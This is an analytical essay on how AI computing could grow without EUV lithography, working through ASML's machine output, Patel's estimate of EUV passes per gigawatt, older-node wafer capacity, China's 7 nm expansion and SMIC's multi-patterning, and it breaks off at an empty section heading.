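# Scaling AI Compute Without Leading-Edge Fabs: Older Chips, Chiplets and Alternative Hardware

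## What the leading-edge bottleneck is and how much computing it allows

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors, and the most efficient ones come from a few factories, or fabs, that own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and EUV machines print the finest patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, so the supply of the best AI chips depends on its output. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 machines of the standard type, or little more than one a week.

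Some scenarios for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do) have computing power growing faster than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines would allow. The extra computing comes from older chip processes that don't need EUV, from packages that join many weaker chips, or from unusual hardware that computes with analog signals or light. This is plausible, since Chinese firms already make AI chips without EUV. The difficulty is producing enough computing power this way, which depends on how fabs make chips.

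### From wafer to server

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The fab builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light, and a lithography machine shines light onto the coating in the pattern of a mask, the stencil for that layer. Other machines then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows, and clean the wafer before the next layer.

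A modern wafer goes through this loop many times. The 3 nm process has about 70 layers of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in the early 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The other 50 or so use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, the previous generation of the technology, with wavelengths of 193 nm and longer. "3 nm" is the name of a node, a generation of chip process, and no longer measures any one feature on the chip. The leading-edge nodes, about 5 nm and below, depend on EUV, but a fab can run 7 nm-class and larger nodes without it.

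The lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, then steps to the next part of the wafer and repeats the pattern. The field limits the size of an ordinary die, which is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer. About sixty full-size dies fit on a wafer. Some will have fatal defects, and the share that works is called the yield.

To make an AI processor, a packaging plant then mounts one or more good dies close beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with dense wiring between them. The stacks consist of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, which is made on different wafers in different fabs. The finished packages go onto boards, which go into servers and then racks, along with central processors and the chips that run the network. The memory and these other chips also use silicon, so they matter when counting wafers.

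### What EUV does, and why output grows slowly

How fine a pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

**half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ represents everything else about the process. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they hold a film of water between lens and wafer, use 193 nm light and an NA of 1.35, so their smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm. Half-pitches in real processes are larger than these limits.

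A fab without EUV can still use DUV to get below 36 nm and make advanced chips, by building each fine layer through several coarser patterning steps (multi-patterning). The extra steps take more machine time and lower yield, and beyond some point they make the layer hardly worth producing.

EUV machines are very hard to build because of the same physics that makes the light useful. The light source fires a laser three times at each of a stream of tin droplets. The first two pulses shape the droplet, and the third blasts it so that it gives off EUV. A researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, that the electrical efficiency of today's sources is in the low single digits of a per cent. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machines steer the light with mirrors, which also absorb some of it. An engineer at Synopsys told the same publication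 that there are six mirrors and each absorbs roughly 40% of the light, which means that 0.6⁶, or less than 5%, gets through. The mask is also a mirror, and a microscopic flaw in it can ruin the pattern.

The mask and the wafer move past each other at high speed on separate stages, and each new layer must align with the one beneath to within about 3 nm. Because the parts' errors add up, most parts must be accurate to better than 1 nm. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer and reassembles them there. The process takes many months.

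Each of the main components has its own specialised supply chain. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, the stage that carries the mask comes from Connecticut, and the German firm Carl Zeiss makes the optics. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and new recruits cannot learn it quickly. His second reason for slow growth is that the suppliers did not try to grow faster until recently. After many booms and busts, people in the industry discount forecasts of AI demand. This is much weaker evidence for a hard ceiling, because people can change their minds.

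The money at stake ought to help change them. An EUV machine costs $300–400 million. By Patel's figures, about $1.2 billion of these machines can support a gigawatt of new AI data centre every year, and each gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build.

### The estimate: two million passes per gigawatt

The industry measures AI build-outs in gigawatts, the electric power that the data centres can draw. Patel estimates how many EUV machines a gigawatt requires, using Rubin, the generation of Nvidia systems that began shipping in 2026, as his example. One gigawatt of Rubin needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. He measures the machines' work in passes, each of which is one exposure of one whole wafer for one layer.

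- The 3 nm wafers take 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes.
- The 5 nm wafers and the DRAM bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes a year.
- Two million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounds up to three and a half machines for each gigawatt a year.

By his count, chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines at the time of the interview. With about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and annual additions rising to 100 in 2030, the world would have about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could support 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

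Patel's intermediate figures imply, though Patel does not say so, that memory takes about 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin. The 5 nm wafers are too few to matter much, so DRAM must account for most of the remaining 0.9 million passes, or around five per DRAM wafer. That fits Semiconductor Engineering's account of memory makers using EUV selectively and DUV for most layers.

The figure of 55,000 wafers may be too high. It implies 18 kilowatts of data centre power per 3 nm wafer, or 300 watts for each of sixty full-size dies. Nvidia's older H100, a single die of nearly full size, draws up to 700 watts before cooling and networking. The figure is right only if well under half of the silicon becomes working AI processors and the rest goes to failed dies, central processors and network chips. That is possible, since Patel says Nvidia is moving nearly all of its central processors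 and network chips to 3 nm too, but he gives no breakdown that would confirm it.

### How firm is the ceiling?

Patel acknowledges that his estimate leaves things out. AI will not get all 700 machines, because phones and PCs also need leading-edge chips. But each machine may produce more than he assumes, because he ignores improvements "for simplicity's sake". Newer models have already more than doubled the capabilities of the first ones, and ASML expects to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts.

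In July, after Patel spoke, ASML said it would add 30% to its EUV capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. From a base of 65 machines, this would give about 85 and then 110, so the output Patel expected at the end of the decade would arrive about two years early. Both increases fit inside existing cleanrooms, according to Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026). In October, ASML's chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that the company wanted to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had started building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for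 2028* (2026).

Actual EUV shipments are harder to determine. ASML sold 67 new lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026, 86 in the second and 113 in the third, but these totals include both EUV machines and the more numerous DUV machines. The increase is therefore only weak evidence that EUV shipments grew.

The table reworks Patel's estimate with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | EUV machines in 2030 | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year |
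|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 700 | 3.5 | 200 |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028, then stays there | 730–780 | 3.5 | 210–220 |
| ASML keeps growing 30% a year to 2030 | 840–890 | 3.5 | 240–255 |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 700 | 2.5 | about 280 |
| Half as many 3 nm wafers per gigawatt | 700 | 2.5 | about 280 |
| Half of all EUV work goes to AI | 700 | 3.5 | 100 |

Faster growth at ASML changes little by 2030, because so much of the fleet is already in place or on order. Throughput matters more, and chipmakers can raise it by upgrading machines they already own. ASML's service and upgrade business brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the company had forecast, because demand for such upgrades was strong.

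Some of the gain will be lost. Finer features need more light per square centimetre, because the random arrival of photons blurs the pattern at this scale, and a larger dose slows the machine. New generations of DRAM also use more EUV layers than older ones, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a set of notes on ASML's July call with investors. The extra layers increase the number of passes per gigawatt.

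The full fleet could sustain 200 gigawatts a year, but machines delivered late in 2030 will make few chips that year. Each machine also needs a fab to house it, which takes two to three years to build. Overall, a range of 100 to 300 gigawatts a year around 2030 seems reasonable. The largest uncertainty is how much leading-edge capacity AI buyers can take from other customers.

### How fast AI computing is growing already

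Even 100 gigawatts a year is enormous compared with what exists. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that all the AI chips sold up to the start of 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July the worldwide figure was in the tens of gigawatts. Patel expected the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts during 2026.

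As for the pace, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate had been roughly sixfold. (An Epoch finding from January 2026, a doubling every seven months, concerned total capacity and not new sales, so the two do not by themselves show a slowdown.)

The EUV ceiling need not slow the existing growth of 2.5-fold a year by much before 2030, which agrees with Patel's view that ASML becomes the tightest constraint only in 2028 or 2029. Four more years of that growth would multiply annual sales of computing power by 39. Raising annual additions from 20 gigawatts to 200 supplies a factor of ten, or a bit less if the starting figure includes the rest of the world's additions in 2026. The remaining factor of about four has to come from more computing per gigawatt,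 an improvement of around 1.4-fold a year. Nvidia has managed more than that between recent generations. But the ceiling severely constrains anyone who wants to grow much faster than the trend, as the post-AGI scenarios require.

### Two equations and a unit

Any proposal to get around the ceiling comes down to two calculations. The first gives the computing:

**Useful computing added per year = wafers × good dies per wafer × peak FLOP/s per die × system efficiency**

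FLOP/s are arithmetic operations per second, and two chips' figures are comparable only when they use the same number format. A chip can do more operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so comparing one chip's 4-bit figure with another's 16-bit figure can badly distort the ratio between them. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, reaches 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Patel puts Rubin at about 5,000 trillion. Designers also choose which format to favour, and Rubin's designers cared mostly about 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic.

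System efficiency is the share of peak performance that goes to useful work after accounting for the time processors spend waiting for memory and for each other. Data sheets don't list it, so it is easy to leave out. Patel compares Hopper, the Nvidia generation of the H100, with its successor Blackwell on two large Chinese models, at a speed of 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. Going by peak arithmetic, Blackwell should be ahead by two or three times. Patel reports a gap on the order of 20 times, although both generations are made on the same node. He attributes it largely to faster links between chips and to how much computing those links connect. The gap will be smaller at slower speeds, since this is a demanding way of running a model, but an error of that size can invalidate a scenario.

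The second equation gives the electricity:

**Power = dies × watts per die × overhead**

"Dies" means the good dies from the first equation, and "overhead" is the factor by which memory, networking, power conversion and cooling raise the total.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives computing per watt, and the number of wafers cancels out. Making more wafers of an inefficient chip raises computing and power use in the same proportion, so efficiency stays the same. Gigawatts alone are therefore a misleading measure of computing. Suppose a chip from an older node does a third as much peak arithmetic per watt as Rubin, and its system efficiency is half of Rubin's. Each watt then yields a sixth as much useful computing. A country with 100 gigawatts of these systems would have as much computing as about 17 gigawatts of Rubin, and it would need 600 gigawatts to match a country with 100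 gigawatts of Rubin.

Chip counts are also an imprecise measure of computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU processors in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

A better unit is the Rubin-equivalent gigawatt, the amount of useful computing that one gigawatt of Nvidia Rubin systems does. It can measure the output of any hardware, however much electricity that hardware draws. In the example just given, 600 gigawatts of old-node systems provide 100 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts. One weakness of the unit is that Rubin is very new. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so there is little experience with large installations. The conversion rate will also differ between tasks, as the Hopper and Blackwell comparison suggests.

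### A running example: 100 gigawatts without EUV

Patel's interviewer asked why, if EUV runs short, chipmakers couldn't go back to 7 nm, losing perhaps half the computing per wafer but gaining another fifty or a hundred gigawatts. Patel granted that computing may become valuable enough for somebody to do this despite the cost and power use. He thought it unlikely on a large scale, because the loss per wafer would be far more than half.

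To check who is right about that proposal, suppose that within three years of AGI, AI developers want 100 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts of computing a year beyond what the EUV fleet provides, and that all of this extra computing has to come from wafers made without EUV. The example starts with the industry as it stands and leaves aside whether AGI itself could speed up the building of fabs and machines.

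Building 100 gigawatts a year by the ordinary route, with Rubin systems, would take 5.5 million 3 nm wafers, 600,000 5 nm wafers and 17 million DRAM wafers annually. It would occupy 350 EUV machines, more than the roughly 260 in ASML's July plan for 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined. At $50 billion a gigawatt, it would cost $5 trillion a year.

A build-out without EUV has to replace the DRAM as well as the processors. If developers moved every logic chip to older nodes but bought the same memory that Rubin uses, the memory alone would still need roughly 80 million EUV passes a year, the work of about 135 machines.

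## Count the wafers that can be made without EUV

Most of the world's chip capacity does not use EUV, but most of the fabs that provide it could not make an AI processor. In January 2025, SEMI (2025), the trade association for chip manufacturing, forecast that the world's fabs could process 33.6 million wafers a month that year, with only 2.2 million of them at 7 nm and below. More than 90% of that capacity is at older nodes, but it is easy to misread the total as the supply available for the 100-gigawatt example.

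### Two counting errors

SEMI's total is in 200 mm equivalents (stated in a footnote), but AI chips are made on 300 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has (300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25 times the area, so the 33.6 million become 14.9 million and the 2.2 million become 980,000. The second figure is close to the one in SEMI (2025), which in June of that year put capacity at 7 nm and below at 982,000 wafers a month, measured in 300 mm wafers.

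Company figures also need to be converted to the same wafer size before they are compared. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, shipped about 9.7 million wafers in 2025, and its Taiwanese rival UMC can make more than 400,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. SMIC's figure is in 200 mm equivalents and UMC's is in 300 mm equivalents. In 300 mm equivalents, SMIC's shipments come to 360,000 a month, whereas the unconverted figure would make them look twice as large as UMC's capacity.

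The other error is to include fabs that make the wrong kind of chip. Read reports in *SEMI Projects 300mm Memory Equipment Investment to Surpass $50 Billion in 2026* that memory fabs account for 4.1 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) counts another 7.9 million 200 mm wafers a month, from fabs that mostly make power chips, sensors and analog circuits. None of these fabs can make dense logic without new equipment.

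SEMI's forecasts imply a total of about 9.7 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. Taking away memory and everything at 7 nm and below leaves 4.4 million, which still includes image sensors, display drivers and power chips.

| Node | 300 mm wafers a month | Use for the example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm and below | 1.16 million (2026) | Largely EUV; perhaps 170,000 without it, plus Intel's |
| 8–45 nm, without memory | about 3.2 million (2026) | Some of it |
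| 50 nm and above | about 6.2 million (2025, including 200 mm fabs) | Too coarse |

The middle row is an estimate. It assumes that SEMI's 8–45 nm class contains nearly all DRAM and flash memory, and subtracts them.

The 170,000 figure is even less certain. Patel's interviewer supposed, without having the numbers at hand, that the industry has about 150,000 wafers a month of 7 nm capacity. SMIC adds an estimated 20,000. The total leaves out Intel's capacity, although Intel also reached this class without EUV. Some of the 150,000 may not count, though, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, uses EUV in its improved 7 nm-class processes.

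SEMI's public figures do not separate 10–22 nm from 28 nm and above, although the difference matters for AI chips. Company reports suggest that firms specializing in older nodes make relatively few wafers at 10–22 nm. UMC gets 14% of its revenue from 22 nm, which probably means fewer than 60,000 wafers a month, and its 14 nm output is limited. SMIC makes some 14 nm chips, but the vast majority of its output is at 28 nm and above. GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nm, having abandoned 7 nm in 2018. TSMC and Intel have more capacity in this range, but much of the 3.2 million is still likely to be 28 nm or coarser.

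### What diverting older fabs would cost

These fabs are busy. SMIC ran at 93.5% of capacity in 2025. UMC ran at 79% in early 2026, which left capacity for about 80,000 wafers a month unused, and UMC expected that gap to shrink. Contract chipmakers' prices rose 5–15% on average between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange, a market research site.

AI developers could easily outbid the current customers. SMIC's 28 nm wafers sold for $1,500 to $2,500 in 2025. At the higher price, a million wafers cost $2.5 billion, a twentieth of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

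The main drawback of turning older fabs over to AI processors is losing the chips they now make for cars, phones, displays and industrial equipment. Many of these products cannot ship if one cheap chip is missing. AI servers likewise need power-management chips, typically made on 28–55 nm processes, and controllers that monitor each server. Many AI processors also sit on silicon interposers, which wire them to their memory and are made on 65 and 55 nm lines. According to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026), TSMC wants to cut its older capacity but is moving cautiously because the customers for its most advanced chips need these parts too. If a government commandeered every older fab for AI processors, it would soon lack the other parts needed to install them.

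Diverting capacity to AI chips also takes time. TrendForce estimates that a new product takes nearly a year to go from finished design to mass production. So in the first year after AGI, an older fab could make AI chips in quantity only if someone had already designed one for that fab's process.

### Building more older-node fabs

An older-node fab is cheaper than a leading-edge one, but not much quicker to build. UMC opened a 22 and 28 nm fab in Singapore in April 2025 and planned to start volume production in 2026. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden should receive its machines in late 2026 and increase production from late 2027, according to *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), an industry list of fab projects. In both cases, volume production comes about a year after the building is ready. SEMI expected most of the fabs that started construction in 2025 to open in 2026 or 2027. Construction and ramp-up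 together therefore take about two to three years, the same as Patel's figure for fabs in general.

The UMC fab cost $5 billion for an initial 30,000 wafers a month, or about $170,000 per monthly wafer of capacity. GlobalFoundries spent $4 billion in Singapore on capacity for 450,000 wafers a year, or about $110,000 per monthly wafer. SEMI's 2025 forecasts for 2 nm and below imply roughly $350,000 per monthly wafer in equipment alone, if spending grows evenly. A 7 nm-class fab without EUV should fall in between, because multi-patterning needs many more machines than a 28 nm process does.

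The extra work is easiest to see in SMIC's newest process, N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut up a Huawei phone chip to examine the process. The immersion limit of 36 nm half-pitch means a full pitch of about 72 nm. To make anything finer, the fab prints coarse lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines. This leaves two walls of film for every printed line, which halves the pitch. Repeating these steps quarters it.

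N+3 has wiring layers at pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which can be made with one round of pitch halving. The lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, and the transistor fins, at about 32 nm, need two rounds. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning, and the fab usually needs more exposures to cut the lines to length. Expanding 7 nm production therefore uses up etch and deposition tools as well as lithography machines.

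Immersion machines are probably the tighter limit. ASML sold 125 of them in 2023, among roughly 400 DUV machines of all kinds, and Nikon, the only other established supplier, sells far fewer. A calculation like Patel's for EUV gives a sense of what they could do. Suppose that a 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion passes, and that a machine handles 200 wafers an hour for 90% of the time:

- One machine makes 200 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 1.6 million passes a year.
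- Divided by 40, that is 39,000 wafers a year, or 3,300 a month.
- 125 machines could support about 4.9 million wafers a year.

The 40 passes and the 200 wafers an hour are round assumptions, and the result could easily be off by half in either direction. Under these assumptions, the immersion machines ASML makes in a single year could support nearly as many 7 nm-class wafers as the 5.5 million 3 nm wafers in the running example. But other fabs need the same machines, including memory fabs and leading-edge fabs, which still use DUV for most layers.

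A used machine adds to its buyer's capacity, but it adds to the world's total only if it was idle before the sale. Otherwise, the sale moves capacity from one fab to another.

The industry is not preparing for an older-node boom, at least outside China. SEMI expects construction to start on 20 new 300 mm fabs or production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026), but these include leading-edge and memory fabs. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts that total 300 mm capacity will grow by only about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. TSMC has even considered switching its second Japanese fab from older nodes to 3 nm, and the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip has sold an older-node site to Micron, which makes memory.

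### China's expansion

TrendForce estimates that Chinese firms account for nearly 70% of the growth in mature 300 mm capacity. SMIC alone has four large fabs recently finished or under construction, which should eventually add about 340,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above. China's share of world capacity at 22–40 nm should rise from 37% in 2026 to 42% in 2028, according to Reuters' *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (2026).

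The plans for 7 nm are more ambitious. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (early 2026) cites two people who said China wants to raise its output of 7 nm- and 5 nm-class chips from under 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years. One of them also gave a target of 500,000 wafers by 2030. The article does not say "a month", but the figures are probably monthly because the starting one matches SMIC's estimated monthly capacity.

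SMIC is copying its Shanghai process at its plants in Beijing and licensing both N+3 and the earlier N+2 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is doing this at the government's direction rather than by choice. Several chipmakers with ties to Huawei are also preparing advanced lines. The first target is more believable now that it doesn't depend on one company's engineers and factories.

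Cost is a useful check on both targets. At $200,000 to $350,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, adding 80,000 wafers a month would cost $16–28 billion. SMIC's whole capital budget is about $8 billion a year, much of it for mature nodes, so the other firms or the state would have to pay a large part. Adding 500,000 wafers a month would cost $100–175 billion. An earlier SEMI forecast put China's spending on all 300 mm equipment at $94 billion from 2026 to 2028. SEMI has since raised its world forecast for those years from $374 billion to about $515 billion, so the China figure is probably too low. I would still be surprised if China reached the full 500,000 in 2030.

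Equipment is the harder constraint. Chinese firms are making progress in etching, deposition and cleaning, and the leaders have early tools that can handle 7 nm, according to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026). One of them, AMEC, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by the end of June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

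China's domestic lithography is well behind. Patel says that all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity runs on ASML's DUV machines. The Shanghai firm SMEE has begun to displace foreign suppliers of i-line machines, but these use 365 nm light and are several generations older than immersion machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from another Shanghai firm, Yuliangsheng, but testing one machine is far from running many in continuous production. Patel is confident that China will make DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by 2030, and guesses that it will make 100 a year by then, which he calls "a shot in the dark". Even if he is right, most of those machines would arrive too late for a three-year build-out starting now.

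### Other ways to print fine features

Three other technologies could replace ASML's EUV machines, but none is close to volume production of AI processors. Nanoimprint presses a patterned stamp into the resist, and Canon has sold machines that do this since 2023. Defects and layer alignment are harder to control than with light, so the first use is more likely to be memory, which tolerates more defects. X-ray lithography uses shorter wavelengths than EUV. Substrate, an American start-up, showed finely printed test patterns in 2025 but had no production machine. By the end of 2025, China had a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many, and points out that ASML took five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production.

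### Wafers for the running example

The table gives low and high counts of the 300 mm wafers available for AI processors per year in the running example. It starts from the industry as it stands at the end of 2026.

| | 7 nm class | 8–45 nm logic | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year, low | 0.5 million | 0 | China doubles its output to 40,000 a month; no chip designs are ready for other fabs |
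| After one year, high | 3 million | 4 million | China reaches 100,000 a month; AI takes all 150,000 elsewhere and a tenth of older logic |
| After three years, low | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | China reaches 100,000 a month; AI gets a third of the 150,000 elsewhere and 5% of older logic |
| After three years, high | 9 million | 16 million | As in the one-year high case, plus 500,000 a month of new 7 nm-class capacity; AI takes a third of older logic |

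The low count for the first year is, if anything, too high, because Huawei's phone chips are made on the same SMIC lines. The high count for the third year requires about 150 more immersion machines. These would have to arrive within the first two years to be productive in time, and would take 60% of ASML's output over that period. Taking a third of older logic capacity would also cause severe shortages elsewhere, including shortages of parts that AI servers need.

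With Rubin, 100 gigawatts takes 6.1 million logic wafers. Nine million 7 nm-class wafers could replace them only if each did about two-thirds as much useful computing as a Rubin wafer. In the low case, each would have to do more than three times as much.

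## Convert an older wafer into AI computing

How much of a Rubin wafer's computing an older wafer can do depends on both the node and the chip design. Their effects are easy to confuse because nobody has made the same AI processor on both an old node and a new one. The node's effect is easier to predict.

### Density, speed and energy

A processor calculates by switching transistors on and off. Smaller transistors fit closer together, so a wafer holds more of them, and each switch moves less electric charge. The energy used is roughly proportional to

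**capacitance × voltage²**

Capacitance is the amount of charge that the transistor and its wires hold per volt. It shrinks roughly in line with their size.

Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers could lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Halving every dimension halved the capacitance and the voltage. Since switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, each switch took ½ × ¼, or an eighth, of the energy. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area and each could switch twice as fast, yet the chip gave off no more heat, because 4 × 2 × ⅛ = 1.

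Leakage ended this, because a transistor that runs at a very low voltage must also turn on at a very low voltage, and such a transistor never turns fully off, so it wastes power even when idle. TSMC's 2019 annual report lists 1.2 V for its 55 nm process, 0.9 V for 28 nm and 0.75 V for every node since 10 nm. Scaling in proportion from 55 nm would have brought 28 nm down to about 0.6 V. A smaller node still saves energy because there is less charge to move, but the saving no longer keeps up with the increase in density, so the chip gets hotter if designers use all the extra transistors at full speed.

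In its 2024 report, TSMC compares the size and power of a typical chip across nodes. The table rescales those figures so that 3 nm equals 1.

| Node | Copies of the chip per wafer | Power for the same work | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.10 | 20 | 0.9 V |
| 16 nm | 0.24 | 4.7 | 0.8 V |
| 7 nm | 0.55 | 2.3 | 0.75 V |
| 5 nm | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.75 V |
| 3 nm | 1 | 1 | 0.75 V |

By this measure, going from 7 nm to 3 nm fits 1.8 times as much circuitry on a wafer. Advertised density gains are larger because they describe logic alone. AnandTech's *TSMC details 3nm process technology* lists logic density gains of 1.8 times from 7 nm to 5 nm and 1.7 times from 5 nm to 3 nm, or 3.1 times overall. But chips also contain memory (SRAM), which has barely shrunk on TSMC's latest nodes. SemiAnalysis estimated that most designs would gain about 30% in density from 5 nm to 3 nm, not the headline 56%.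 That estimate is close to the 35% in TSMC's series.

The speed gains are smaller. AnandTech reports that, at the same power, the move to 5 nm raises speed by 15% and the move to 3 nm raises it by another 10–15%. Designers can instead keep the speed the same and cut power by 30% with the first move and by another 25–30% with the second, but they can't get the full speed gain and the full power saving together.

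The power figures are less certain than the density figures. Multiplying AnandTech's steps together gives about twice the power at 7 nm as at 3 nm, a little less than TSMC's 2.3 times. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* that argues for making AI chips on older nodes, puts the ratio at only 1.4. It relies partly on scaling equations that stop at 7 nm, so TSMC's figures are probably better for nodes below 7 nm.

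### How SMIC gets 7 nm-class density without EUV

SMIC's N+3 is the best public evidence of how far DUV can go. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from a firm that takes chips apart, identified it as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. Ahmad and Wagner then worked out how SMIC probably makes the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which an immersion machine can easily manage.
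2. A first round of pitch halving leaves walls of film 64 nm apart.
3. A second round leaves walls 32 nm apart.
4. The fab etches this pattern into the silicon, and uses further masks to cut away the fins that the circuit doesn't need.

This is quadruple patterning, which SMIC also uses for the lowest layer of wiring, where the pitch is 32.5 nm. Only the first set of lines comes directly from a mask. The position of every later line depends on the width of the first lines and the thickness of both films, so small errors in any of these carry through to the finished pattern. In SMIC's lowest layer, wire widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, and the trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. The cutting masks must also line up with the finished pattern, including any errors in its position.

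TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, needs only double patterning for its finest wires, which have a pitch of about 40 nm. It also uses EUV on some layers, which TSMC says reduces the number of masks.

The two processes are almost equally dense. SMIC's N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N6 has 107.7 million. Gates are 57 nm apart in both, so the 5% difference comes entirely from the height of the transistor rows, which is 228 nm on N+3 and 240 nm on N6. SMIC saves height by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6.

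Intel's 18A process, used for its newest processors, is much better than N+3, even though N+3's wiring pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in those processors. 18A moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front.

SMIC needs more masks and tighter alignment to reach its density, which raises the cost, though Ahmad and Wagner don't say by how much per wafer. Designers also have fewer types of cell to choose from. N6 offers compact cells with two fins per transistor and faster cells with three, but the Huawei chip seems to use only the compact kind. An AI processor made the same way would have no faster cells for the circuits that limit its clock speed.

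Yield is a bigger worry, because AI processors are much larger than phone chips. If defects are scattered evenly, then

**yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)**

Epoch AI gives an example that assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip. At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die would yield 35% and an 800 mm² die only 12%, though designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part. This suggests why Huawei cut the dies in its AI processors from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the new Ascend 950. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for such chips, but Huawei is using it for the Ascend 950, with two of the smaller dies in each package.

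### The efficiency gap in phones

Huawei's fastest phone core draws 4.5 W. One of Apple's efficiency cores does 20% more integer work on 1 W. That makes Apple's core 5.4 times as efficient, but most of the gap probably doesn't come from the process node.

If N+3 uses as much power as TSMC's 7 nm process, the move to 3 nm accounts for a factor of 2.3. That leaves a factor of 2.4 for differences in design and in how close each core runs to its maximum speed. Huawei runs its fastest core near the top of its speed range, where a small increase in speed takes a lot more power.

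Huawei's cores also show how much design matters. Between the last two generations, its middle and smallest cores both moved from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3, but the smallest became 45% more efficient on integer work and the middle one became 7% less efficient. A phone core is therefore a poor guide to the efficiency of an AI processor, whose design is completely different.

### How much further DUV can go

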